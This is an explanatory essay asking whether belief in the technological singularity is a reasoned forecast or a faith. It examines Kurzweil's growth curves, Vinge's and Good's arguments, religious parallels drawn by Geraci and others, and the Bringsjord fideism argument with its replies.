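# Is the technological singularity a belief or a forecast?

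## What the singularity is, and what the two sides disagree about

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, outruns human ability to foresee or control it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, expects it in 2045, a date he bases on charts of how fast computing has improved. John Horgan, a science journalist, calls the same prediction a cult. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that believers in the singularity are too smart to worship God, "so they worship tech". He also recalls debating Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating progress in computers and other technologies, and Horgan replied that research on cancer, schizophrenia and how brains make minds had barely advanced.

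Others have also seen a resemblance to religion. An essay in The New York Review of Books found "clear affinities" between Kurzweil's ideas and some that have been central in religion. Defenders of the singularity consider it a reasonable forecast, and critics disagree, whatever they think of AI itself. Horgan, for example, admits that ChatGPT surprised him and that he no longer treats the subject as a joke, but he remains a critic.

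### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam describes a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The sentence contains no date and does not mention thinking machines. Later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's summary, and it is unclear which of them chose the word.

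Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, a function takes on almost every possible value infinitely often, so its values neither climb steadily towards infinity nor settle on any limit. One sentence in a memoir is not enough evidence to tell whether either man meant the phrase so precisely.

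In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause. He argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, quoted both von Neumann and Good and joined their ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches. The intelligence might be a computer's, but large networks might also "wake up" together with their users, the link between person and machine might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain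 itself. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period, rather than a single event, in which change is so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the power and cost-effectiveness of information technologies improve exponentially across successive technologies. In his version, people merge with their machines instead of being left behind by them, as they are in Good's. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects AI to pass human intelligence by the end of this decade and people to connect their brains directly to it by 2045.

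### Three claims under one name

These writers did not all predict the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, pointed out in 2007 that the usual meanings of "singularity" conflict with one another.

One of them is accelerating change, the claim that technology improves at a rising pace and will continue to do so. Charts of this trend are direct evidence for or against the claim, which can be true without any sudden change. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which places him in this group.

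An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. A long smooth trend is neither necessary for it nor enough to guarantee it. Vinge accepted that engineers might build very powerful hardware that never "woke up", and he thought that progress would then stop.

Finally, the horizon is a claim about what forecasters can foresee. Vinge wrote that past some point "our models must be discarded", and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. A chart of chip prices may support the claim about acceleration, but it provides little evidence about whether machines will redesign themselves, and even less about what anyone will be able to foresee.

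The idea of a horizon also conflicts with detailed forecasts of what lies beyond it. Kurzweil describes microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain and, by the end of the century, a machine intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. He adds that the superhuman minds will seem like devoted servants to people who decline enhancement. If nobody can see past the horizon, nobody can know such details. He acknowledges the difficulty but says that looking past the horizon is hard "although not impossible", because humans can think abstractly enough to say something meaningful about life after it. Yet in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he explains the term by saying that a singularity is so far beyond our understanding that "we can't even imagine what will happen".

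He cannot fully maintain both. The milder reading, that we can't predict the details but can still make general statements, is easier to defend. But the same is true of most forty-year forecasts, so it gives little reason for a special word.

### Three growth curves

Much of the argument depends on the shape of a curve, and different shapes are easy to confuse. Kurzweil tells a parable about a lake owner who judges it safe to go on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the lake. A few weeks later the pads cover all of it, because seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128.

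That is exponential growth, growth with a constant doubling time T:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

If there is one pad at the start and the number doubles every week, there are 8 after three weeks, 128 after seven and 16,384 after fourteen. The number becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

The parable breaks off just where the formula does. If 128 pads fill the lake, an eighth doubling needs a second lake. Growth that runs into a ceiling K often follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off:

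x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

With the same start and a limit of 128 pads, the lake has 7.6 pads after three weeks and about 64 after seven.

In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula contains an end date t*:

x(t) = C / (t* − t)

If C is 8 and the end date is week 8, one pad becomes two after four weeks, four after two more, eight after one more, and sixteen after another half week. The waiting times (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on) add up to 8 weeks, so infinitely many doublings fit in before week 8, when the formula is undefined.

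| Week | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 128) | Hyperbolic (end date week 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 42.9 | 4 |
| 7 | 128 | 64.3 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 181 | 75.2 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 85.6 | none |
| 14 | 16,384 | 127.0 | none |

Anyone counting pads from the shore in week 3 would struggle to tell exponential growth from logistic growth. The hyperbolic curve appears to grow the slowest until a few hours before it ends.

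Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* applies the term when a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity. Kurzweil illustrates the mathematical idea with the hyperbola y = 1/x, but the growth he forecasts is exponential, and in places "double" exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both stay finite at every date, though a double exponential such as 2^(2^t) passes four billion by t = 5. A reply in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), apparently from Kurzweil, concedes that both kinds of trend reach "fantastic levels eventually" but never a mathematical singularity.

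### Kelly's objection and the event horizon

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objects in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes seems to shoot upwards at its right-hand edge, wherever the drawing stops. If the curve is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep now looks flat, and the steep part is at the new edge. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

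Kelly's evidence was Kurzweil's own chart, "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones from the first life to the personal computer, with how long ago each occurred on one axis and the time until the next milestone on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. Kevin Drum, who wrote for Washington Monthly, extended the line to the present day, which implied that the singularity was happening now.

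The line slopes at roughly one to one, so each wait is a fixed fraction of the time then remaining before the chart's zero. Waits that shrink this way follow the hyperbolic pattern, and whoever draws the chart sets the end date by choosing where to put zero. If zero were in 1800, the same rule would end in 1800.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agrees that forecasters should not extend such a line, because the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. They may extend a straight line if time is on an ordinary scale and the measured value is on a logarithmic one, but only after checking that the technology will not saturate. He says that "singularity" is his metaphor for the event horizon of a black hole, the surface past which an outside observer cannot easily see, where densities are large but finite. He never meant a point of infinity. Growth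 along a smooth curve can still have far larger consequences at one stage than at another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the step from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic plot but had far larger consequences.

This refutes the charge that Kurzweil mistook an exponential for something infinite, and his book had already said that the growth rates "remain finite". It is a weaker answer to Kelly's other point, that the curve alone doesn't determine a date, because someone has to decide what level counts as transformative. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s because human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He chooses the mid-2040s, when he expects the computing capacity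 produced worldwide each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

The threshold of a billion is a judgement. If capacity doubled steadily once a year, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by ten years. Forecasts can legitimately include such choices, since an engineer who forecasts when a town will need a second bridge also has to decide how long a queue is too long. But the 2045 date therefore depends partly on a decision that better data on computing can't correct, even if the data can correct the measurements.

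### Induction, faith and three separate questions

Defenders who point to charts are relying on induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from a trend's past values to its future ones. Everybody reasons this way every day. Induction never amounts to proof, because the conclusion can be false even when every observation is correct, and in the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked whether anything justifies it. People still tell better inductions from worse ones. For example, parents whose child has grown six centimetres a year since the age of four don't expect that growth to continue throughout adulthood.

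Critics who call the singularity a faith mean that it is a belief people hold more firmly than the evidence allows and are ready to keep when the evidence turns against it. Plenty of religious people would reject that definition, because they mean by faith a trust in someone, and they think they have grounds for it. This section uses the critics' definition, which does not cover every bad forecast. Someone who extends a curve too far but gives up the prediction on seeing the curve bend has made an ordinary mistake. Vinge said in advance that if his prediction were wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep it rising. It would be odd for him to specify this if he believed in the singularity purely on faith.

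People can also have grounds for predicting the singularity other than induction or faith. Good argued from what clever machines could do, without relying on trend data. A religious Belief is also not the same as one held on faith. A prediction could promise eternal life and have excellent data behind it, while a gambler's faith in his lucky number isn't religious.

There are three separate questions here: whether the singularity will happen, whether anyone is justified in expecting it, and why people expect it. The first will be settled by what happens. The second depends on the evidence and arguments a person has at the time, so a forecaster can be reasonable and still be wrong. Someone who got the year 2045 from a dream would not have been reasonable, even if the singularity happened that year. If 2030 passes with no superhuman intelligence, Vinge's dates will have been wrong, but that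 won't settle whether he was justified in proposing them in 1993.

Why people believe in the singularity is a question for biography and psychology. Kurzweil writes that his grandfather once handled manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci and spoke of it as if he had touched the work of God. He says the religion he grew up in was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas." Horgan writes of Kurzweil's yearning for immortality. Either may explain a good deal about Kurzweil, but neither has any bearing on whether computing became cheaper. Motive can matter indirectly to whether a forecast is justified, if it led the forecaster to choose certain data or set a threshold in a certain place. A critic who alleges this has to show it in the data or the threshold.

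Horgan's 2025 column contains both an argument against the forecast and a remark about the people who believe it. He recalls saying in San Jose that medicine had made little headway against cancer and schizophrenia. That is a reason to doubt a forecast of general acceleration, and Kurzweil would need to answer it whatever the audience's reasons for attending. The remark about believers is Horgan's line about worshipping tech.

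## The case that singularity belief has the structure of a religion

Horgan's line about worshipping tech is a gibe, but Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued the same comparison in detail. Geraci, then a professor at Manhattan College in New York, read popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) had described people copying their minds into machines, a process known as uploading, well before Kurzweil made the idea famous.

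In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in these books: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) add a dualistic view of the universe and list it first.

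### The four features

The ancient works include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and the Jewish books 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. In all of them, God will soon defeat the forces that make good people suffer and will found a kingdom where the saved live for ever in glorified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) cites these works as a group without matching verses to pages, but some matches are easy to supply.

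Singularity belief shares a dualism with religious texts such as 4 Ezra, in which an angel explains that God made "not one world but two", the present one and the one to come. Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide mind from body, software from hardware, and machine from biology. They value the mind and think the body holds it back. Kurzweil told *Rolling Stone* that a person is "a mind file" without a backup.

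**Alienation.** Ezra complains that Babylon prospers while Jerusalem lies in ruins. Moravec complains that the brain learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies. He calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

**An imminent new world.** Revelation promises a new heaven and a new earth, where death will be no more. Moravec foresees a "Mind Fire" of thinking machines spreading across the cosmos, and Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". The outcome is certain in the ancient texts because God has planned it, and in the modern ones because evolution guarantees it. Geraci and Robinson also find two stages in both. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's version, machines first give people a comfortable life on earth, which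 Geraci likens to Eden, and uploaded minds later replace biological life.

**Purified bodies.** Paul tells the Corinthians that the body is sown a physical body and raised a spiritual one. Uploaded minds would live first in robots and later in simulated worlds, where, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". He and Moravec also expect computers to simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals.

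Kurzweil has openly called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion, and Geraci credits him with intellectual honesty for doing so.

Parallels like these could be a coincidence, but Geraci thinks Western technologists inherited the pattern, and he supports this with a comparison to Japan. In Shinto and Buddhist traditions, manufactured objects can share in the sacred, and Shinto priests often performed rituals for the first industrial robots installed in Japanese factories. Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, though he has also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In Geraci's account, Japanese people welcome robots as companions, while the idea of using them to escape the body has spread mainly in the West. If people with similar machines expect different things from them, culture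 probably shapes some of those expectations.

The comparison between Japan and America is suggestive, but it mostly concerns how people receive robots. It doesn't compare Japanese and American forecasts of machine capability made from the same data. It is also disputed whether singularity belief descends from Christianity. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is a secular version of Christian providence. Hans Blumenberg replied that the idea developed independently, in opposition to theology. If Blumenberg is right, Kurzweil's belief in accelerating progress could come from the Enlightenment and owe little to the Book of Revelation.

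### Immortal software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot focuses on the promise of immortality. She uses the term "technological supernaturalism" for the belief that future machines with godlike powers will bring people back as software that never dies. Some of the parallels she draws with religion are close in wording as well as in idea. Kurzweil writes that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and that it is better to squint at it from the corner of the eye. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury said that the light in which God dwells was too bright for him to look into directly.

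Proudfoot also examines whether the promise makes sense. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern, which a computer could carry as well as a brain can. But a computer can copy a pattern twice. Call the original person A and the two uploads B and C. If having A's pattern makes B the same person as A, then it makes C the same person as A too:

B = A and C = A, therefore B = C

Yet B might be playing chess in one machine while C sleeps in another. A defender could say that an upload is the original person only if no other upload of that person exists, but then whether you survived would depend on whether somebody had made another copy elsewhere. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested giving up the question of identity and accepting that being replaced by such a copy is about as good as ordinary survival. He may be right, but this would still be less than the promised eternal life.

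This objection applies only to uploading as a way to survive. A machine could surpass every human engineer even if nobody survived by being uploaded.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, describes in *More Everything Forever* (2025, chapter "Machines of Loving Grace") how personal the singularity's promise is for Kurzweil. Kurzweil was 22 when his father, a conductor, died in 1970, and he keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He wants a future AI to recreate his father from these, from DNA taken from the grave, and from memories that microscopic robots would collect from the brains of people who knew him. He has already given his father's writings to a language model, and said in 2024 that using it was very much like talking to his father.

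Becker places the singularity within an "ideology of technological salvation", and his main objection to its language is that it presents the singularity as inevitable. Kurzweil writes that we *will* have nanotechnology and *will* fill the universe with our intelligence, rather than that we may or could choose to. Becker argues that this language excuses the developers, who can say they only uncovered a route technology was bound to take.

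### The Rapture for nerds

Many people know the comparison with religion only as a joke. Some evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, in which Christ will lift believers bodily into heaven before the final disasters. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod usually gets the credit for the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", which appears in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), though someone may have used it earlier. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called their 2012 comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained in 2010 that computer science departments had as many singularity books as evangelical bookshops had pictures of the Rapture.

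Horgan's 2008 complaint in *IEEE Spectrum* was more practical. He said that scientists should help to solve the world's problems instead of "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". He stands by that line in his 2025 column, but he now worries more about power, because some of the believers are billionaires with influence over the American government. He cites Altman's remark that once there is a powerful superintelligence, addressing climate change "will not be particularly difficult", and answers that AI data centres are making climate change worse today. Critics of religion have long made a similar complaint, that the promise of heaven makes present harm seem less urgent.

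Horgan's word "cult" is harder to justify. It usually means a group whose members may not question the leader and are penalized if they leave. Horgan describes wealth, ambition and political access instead. Geraci mentions a 2010 *Popular Science* article that rejected the word "cultish" for Singularity University, a training institute that Kurzweil co-founded, and called the participants "stunningly sane brainiacs". Most people who build robots also don't depend on these ideas. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

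### Does the resemblance count against the forecast?

Even if Geraci is right about every parallel, the parallels concern what Kurzweil and Moravec predict, and a prediction can resemble scripture whatever the evidence for it. Prophets wrote about plenty and ruin long before scientists did, so any large forecast of plenty or ruin will sound like prophecy. For example, in 1801 Edward Jenner predicted that vaccination would annihilate smallpox, "the most dreadful scourge of the human species", and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell and scorch the Earth in several billion years, which resembles the prediction in the Second Letter of Peter that the elements will melt with fervent heat.

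Becker recalls reading a pseudonymous Twitter post early in 2020 that predicted hundreds of thousands of COVID-19 cases in the United States by the end of March. It seemed so unlikely that he looked for a mistake, but he couldn't find one, and within weeks he knew there wasn't one. He concludes that nobody should simply laugh Kurzweil off. Accordingly, most of his own case against the singularity is technical, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the singularity resembles the prophecies in the Book of Revelation.

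Geraci is mainly interested in influence. He argues that the promises shape public debate and research funding whether or not they are plausible, and he notes that the United States Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill. But in *Engineering Prophecies* he also writes that the parallels call the likelihood of immortal robot bodies into question, and he considers the argument that no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. That argument bears on the forecast because it appeals to a track record. But it works only if ancient prophecies are a fair sample for judging modern forecasts, and Geraci acknowledges that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to actual technological achievements.

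If Western culture did supply the pattern, this weakens one kind of support for the singularity. Someone might reason that so many clever people expect it that there must be something in it. How much their agreement is worth depends on a ratio:

P(many people expect it, if it is coming) / P(many people expect it, if it is not)

A ratio of 4 would make their agreement fairly good evidence. If a culture full of apocalyptic stories would produce just as many believers whether or not a singularity is coming, the ratio is about 1 and their number is not evidence for or against it. Measurements of computer performance would keep whatever weight they had before.

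The parallels also fit some predictions much better than others. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on uploading, contempt for the body or resurrection. He did write that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which sounds like a promise of salvation. But he also made the benefits conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. The writers Geraci studies also disagree with one another. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Someone can reject immortal software and a universe that wakes up, and still expect machines to design better machines.

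Defenders can point to further differences from religion. Their forecasts need no supernatural agent, since people would build the machines out of ordinary matter. One exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who identifies the final state of the universe with God. Singularity forecasts also have no revealed text. Geraci reports that Singularity University used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, but any reader may correct a textbook, and criticising Kurzweil's chart, as Kelly and Drum did, is not heresy. Forecasters can also revise their dates, but religious groups have sometimes done the same, so this is a difference only when new evidence prompts the revision.

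Of the religious features listed, only inevitability directly concerns the strength of the evidence. When Kurzweil writes as though nothing could prevent the singularity, he claims more than any inference from past trends could support, even with perfect data. This is a fault whether or not the habit has a religious origin.

### Supporters who accept the comparison

Some supporters don't mind the comparison with religion. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and computer scientist formerly at the European Space Agency, is a prominent transhumanist, meaning he wants people to overcome their biological limits through technology. He agrees with a critic that transhumanism resembles a religion, but calls it an "unreligion" because he thinks it has many of religion's benefits without the drawbacks. Prisco helped found the Turing Church. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, the church has a Discord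 server and a newsletter but no altar or steeple, and it aims to create God with the help of technology.

Lincoln Cannon wrote *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) as president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, in reply to a magazine article by Matthew Bailey. He agrees with Bailey that the singularity is not in itself a religion and that religious people can accept it. Bailey worried that religious language would lead others to take the idea less seriously, but Cannon thinks nothing is more motivating for people who take religion seriously.

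Cannon says he actively argues against blind faith. The faith he recommends is trust that reflects both how ignorant we are and how far we can shape the future. A farmer who plants in spring has that kind of faith, which is not what critics mean by the word. Cannon also says he does not necessarily consider himself a believer in the singularity. His essay is therefore weak evidence that defenders concede the charge.

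Other defenders distance themselves from religion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about superintelligent machines, avoids the word "singularity" partly because of its millenarian associations.

### Two ways to define religion

Whether any of this amounts to a religion depends on the definition. If religion means belief in gods or spirits, belief in an intelligence explosion doesn't qualify. Cannon prefers a dictionary entry that includes the superhuman, and a superintelligent machine would be superhuman by definition. David Chidester, a historian of religions, defines religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Geraci uses this definition to classify transhumanism as a religious movement.

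Other definitions identify a religion by its functions, meaning what its beliefs and practices do for people. In an interview with UZH News, Michael Latzer, who studies media at the University of Zurich, lists functions such as transcendental experience, giving meaning, reducing complexity and explaining the inexplicable. He argues that algorithms fulfil some of them. He says that algorithms, by filtering and recommending, spare people the despair of having too many options, as faith in God does in traditional religions. This definition is broad, since a service that recommends films also reduces complexity.

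A Swiss survey result that also reflects the functional approach makes singularity belief look widespread. SRF reports that in a study by Latzer, 45 percent of Swiss internet users said they believed in a future superintelligence, and 25 percent of regular ChatGPT users expected the technology to make it possible to overtake biological evolution. The figures most likely come from the Swiss part of the *World Internet Project*, an international research programme, which surveyed a representative sample of Swiss internet users aged 14 and over online (University of Zurich, 2025). *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology* (Latzer, Festic and colleagues, 2025) presents the Swiss results on this subject under the heading "digital everyday religion".

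The 45 percent figure measures how common an expectation is. SRF's German phrase, *glauben an*, like the English "believe in", can mean either expecting something to exist or putting one's trust in it. Someone who had followed the progress of AI for years and someone who hoped a machine would save her could both say yes. Believing in a future superintelligence is also different from believing in the singularity, because progress might slow after the first such machine, and the respondents may have had very different dates in mind.

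Under a functional definition of religion, two people can make the same prediction and only one of them count as religious. An engineer might think superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2040, adjust her pension and think no more about it. A member of the Turing Church might find fellowship and purpose in the same prediction, though that makes it no more or less likely to come true.

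### How millennial thinking can bias a forecast

James Hughes, a sociologist and former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, makes the narrower claim that enthusiasm for the singularity is a modern form of millennialism, the expectation that a perfect age is about to replace the present one. In an essay for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he finds millennialism in secular movements as well as religious ones.

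Hughes thinks almost anyone who studies possible catastrophes or utopias is prone to the same habits of thought. They may be too hopeful or too gloomy, treat the outcome as fated, or believe that a small group has a special mission to bring it about or prevent it. He does not conclude that the singularity is a delusion. These habits can distort a forecast even when its subject is real. He also sees some good in them, because they can push institutions to act on a danger they would otherwise ignore.

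The millennium bug shows how a technical problem can attract apocalyptic predictions. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so some computers would have confused 2000 with 1900, and companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. Meanwhile, some preachers and survivalists predicted the collapse of civilisation. The software fault was real despite their excitement, but it didn't make collapse likely.

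To apply Hughes's claim to a singularity forecast, a critic would have to find the bias in the forecast itself. The critic could check whether the forecaster considered any outcome between paradise and extinction. Vinge did, since he allowed that the machines might never wake up.

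## The case that singularity belief rests on faith rather than evidence

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) examine only the argument that believers give, not their psychology. They conclude that people who expect the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe in it with little or no evidence, and that this would remain true even if the singularity arrived.

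The three authors are not hostile to AI. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, conceded in 1992 that a machine would one day pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a written conversation, though he gave no date. In the 2012 chapter, he and his co-authors test the narrow claim that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. This claim does not include uploading.

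### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

"Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic" places the singularity in a class of events it calls "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed". An event is weighty if rational people would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning that it was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has yet observed, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. The paper's model cases are the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection. It says explicitly that it is not calling the singularity supernatural, only that belief in it, like belief in a miracle, raises the question of what could entitle anyone to hold it.

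"Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic" describes three kinds of believer in claims such as the singularity's arrival. A rationalist believes such a claim only if a logically valid argument supports it and the premises are all at least probable. An empiricist requires direct perception of the being or event, perhaps with some deduction. A fideist believes even though every available argument has at least one premise that is no more likely to be true than false.

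To grade the premises they borrow a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Its upper half looks like this:

| Grade | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" |
| Evident | A healthy, sober person sees a coffee cup in front of her |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The standard for a murder conviction in the United States |
| Probable | Jones more likely did it than not, which is too weak to convict him |
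| Counterbalanced | A rational person would not bet either way |

Four negative grades lie below these, down to "certainly false". Strong rationalists require premises that are certain, moderate rationalists require premises that are evident, and weak rationalists require only premises that are probable. The authors describe themselves as strong rationalists, so they think anyone who believes in an event of this class should have an outright proof. They also adopt the rule that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

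Christianity rates fairly well on this scheme. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion at Oxford, argues that God's existence is more probable than not, which makes him a weak rationalist. The paper argues that singularity believers do not meet even the standard for weak rationalism.

### Minds that compute more than Turing machines can

The authors examine an argument that goes back to Good and was given its modern form by the philosopher David Chalmers: people will create human-level AI, which will create something better, which will lead to superintelligence. They accept that the argument is valid and mainly attack the premise that people will create human-level AI.

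Their criticism relies on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of instructions, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Ordinary digital computers can compute only what a Turing machine can, and no Turing machine can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that could, such as the infinite-time Turing machine, which completes infinitely many steps and then carries on.

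If human minds work like one of these stronger machines, AI runs on ordinary computers, and a Turing machine could carry out the process of building AI, then AI can never match people. These assumptions are consistent with one another, so logic and mathematics alone cannot establish the premise that human-level AI will come.

This is correct, but it proves very little. It is also consistent with logic and mathematics that the Sun will fail to rise tomorrow.

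"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" argues that the premise is not beyond reasonable doubt either, because people who think minds exceed Turing machines have not been shown to be wrong beyond reasonable doubt. It cites two earlier works that Selmer Bringsjord co-wrote in defence of their view. But the mere possibility that they are right is not enough for reasonable doubt. A defence lawyer can't win a murder case by pointing out that the evidence is consistent with an unknown identical twin, unless there is some reason to think the twin exists.

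Michael Anissimov, a futurism writer whose reply appears with the chapter, says its authors have no such reason. He thinks Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favour treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He suspects the authors are relying on an intuition that humans are special, and points out that science has repeatedly overturned such intuitions, for example by placing humans within the animal kingdom. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) surveys animal intelligence and AI and similarly finds it "increasingly difficult to consider humans uniquely intelligent".

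Anissimov treats the authors as asserting that minds exceed Turing machines, but they only suppose it in the passage he quotes. A supposition is enough to show that the premise isn't certain, so his reply fails on that point, though it succeeds against the claim about reasonable doubt. He also appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything an algorithm can. The thesis doesn't establish that thinking is an algorithm, so he has to rely on cognitive science for that.

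In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers a companion paper in which Bringsjord used the same theory to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans can compute more than Turing machines can. If they can, he argues, something in nature must make it possible, and engineers might build the same thing into a machine.

The computer scientist William Rapaport wrote *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) as the "yes" side of a planned debate book, with Bringsjord to argue "no." Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. No such argument has won general acceptance, as the proof that the halting problem is not computable did. He concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed. This removes one obstacle to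 forecasting human-level AI, but it isn't evidence for such a forecast.

### Whether the premises are at least probable

A defender can give up certainty and say only that each premise is probable. The authors acknowledge this option but say they have not seen such humility among people who proclaim superintelligent machines. They overlooked at least one example. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), Bostrom had already defended his earlier claim that people should assign "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years.

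They then give two reasons for thinking that the premises are not even probable. One is that although people had worked on formal reasoning since Aristotle and had extremely fast hardware, no machine in 2012 could solve problems as well as a mediocre novice programmer. They concede that "this isn't much of an argument".

Some critics argue that anyone who knows machines will probably become more intelligent than people must know what the difference in intelligence consists of. They report searching the literature for an account of it and finding none. They don't count greater speed as such a difference. Programmers have long known that checking every possible continuation would produce perfect chess, and these critics wouldn't be impressed by aliens who could run that procedure on faster hardware. They think defenders of singularity belief need to identify a difference between the functions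 that people can compute and those that the machines can.

But people often know that one thing exceeds another without being able to explain the difference. They could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice long before they knew that heat was the motion of molecules. Chalmers also denies that intelligence depends on which class of functions a system can compute. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think any human is near its upper limit.

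In his reply, printed after the chapter, Vinge agrees that it would be absurd to call 2012 software superintelligent because it ran very fast, but he says this is the wrong comparison. He asks readers to imagine a machine that has passed the Turing test and is then run much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity" in 1993. At a thousand times human speed, such a machine would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. That speed would matter to a company with a million such machines, whether or not they count as superintelligent.

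### Planning for an event without believing in it

Vinge also objects to the standard of proof. "Pure rationalism is not much use outside of mathematics," he writes. Scientists do better with observations and experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but he thinks this is rarely possible for the future of engineering. He therefore recommends that planners prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that show which one is unfolding.

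Planning for singularity scenarios doesn't require faith, because the planner doesn't have to believe that any of them will happen. A town can build a flood wall without believing that a flood is coming. Chalmers similarly says that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

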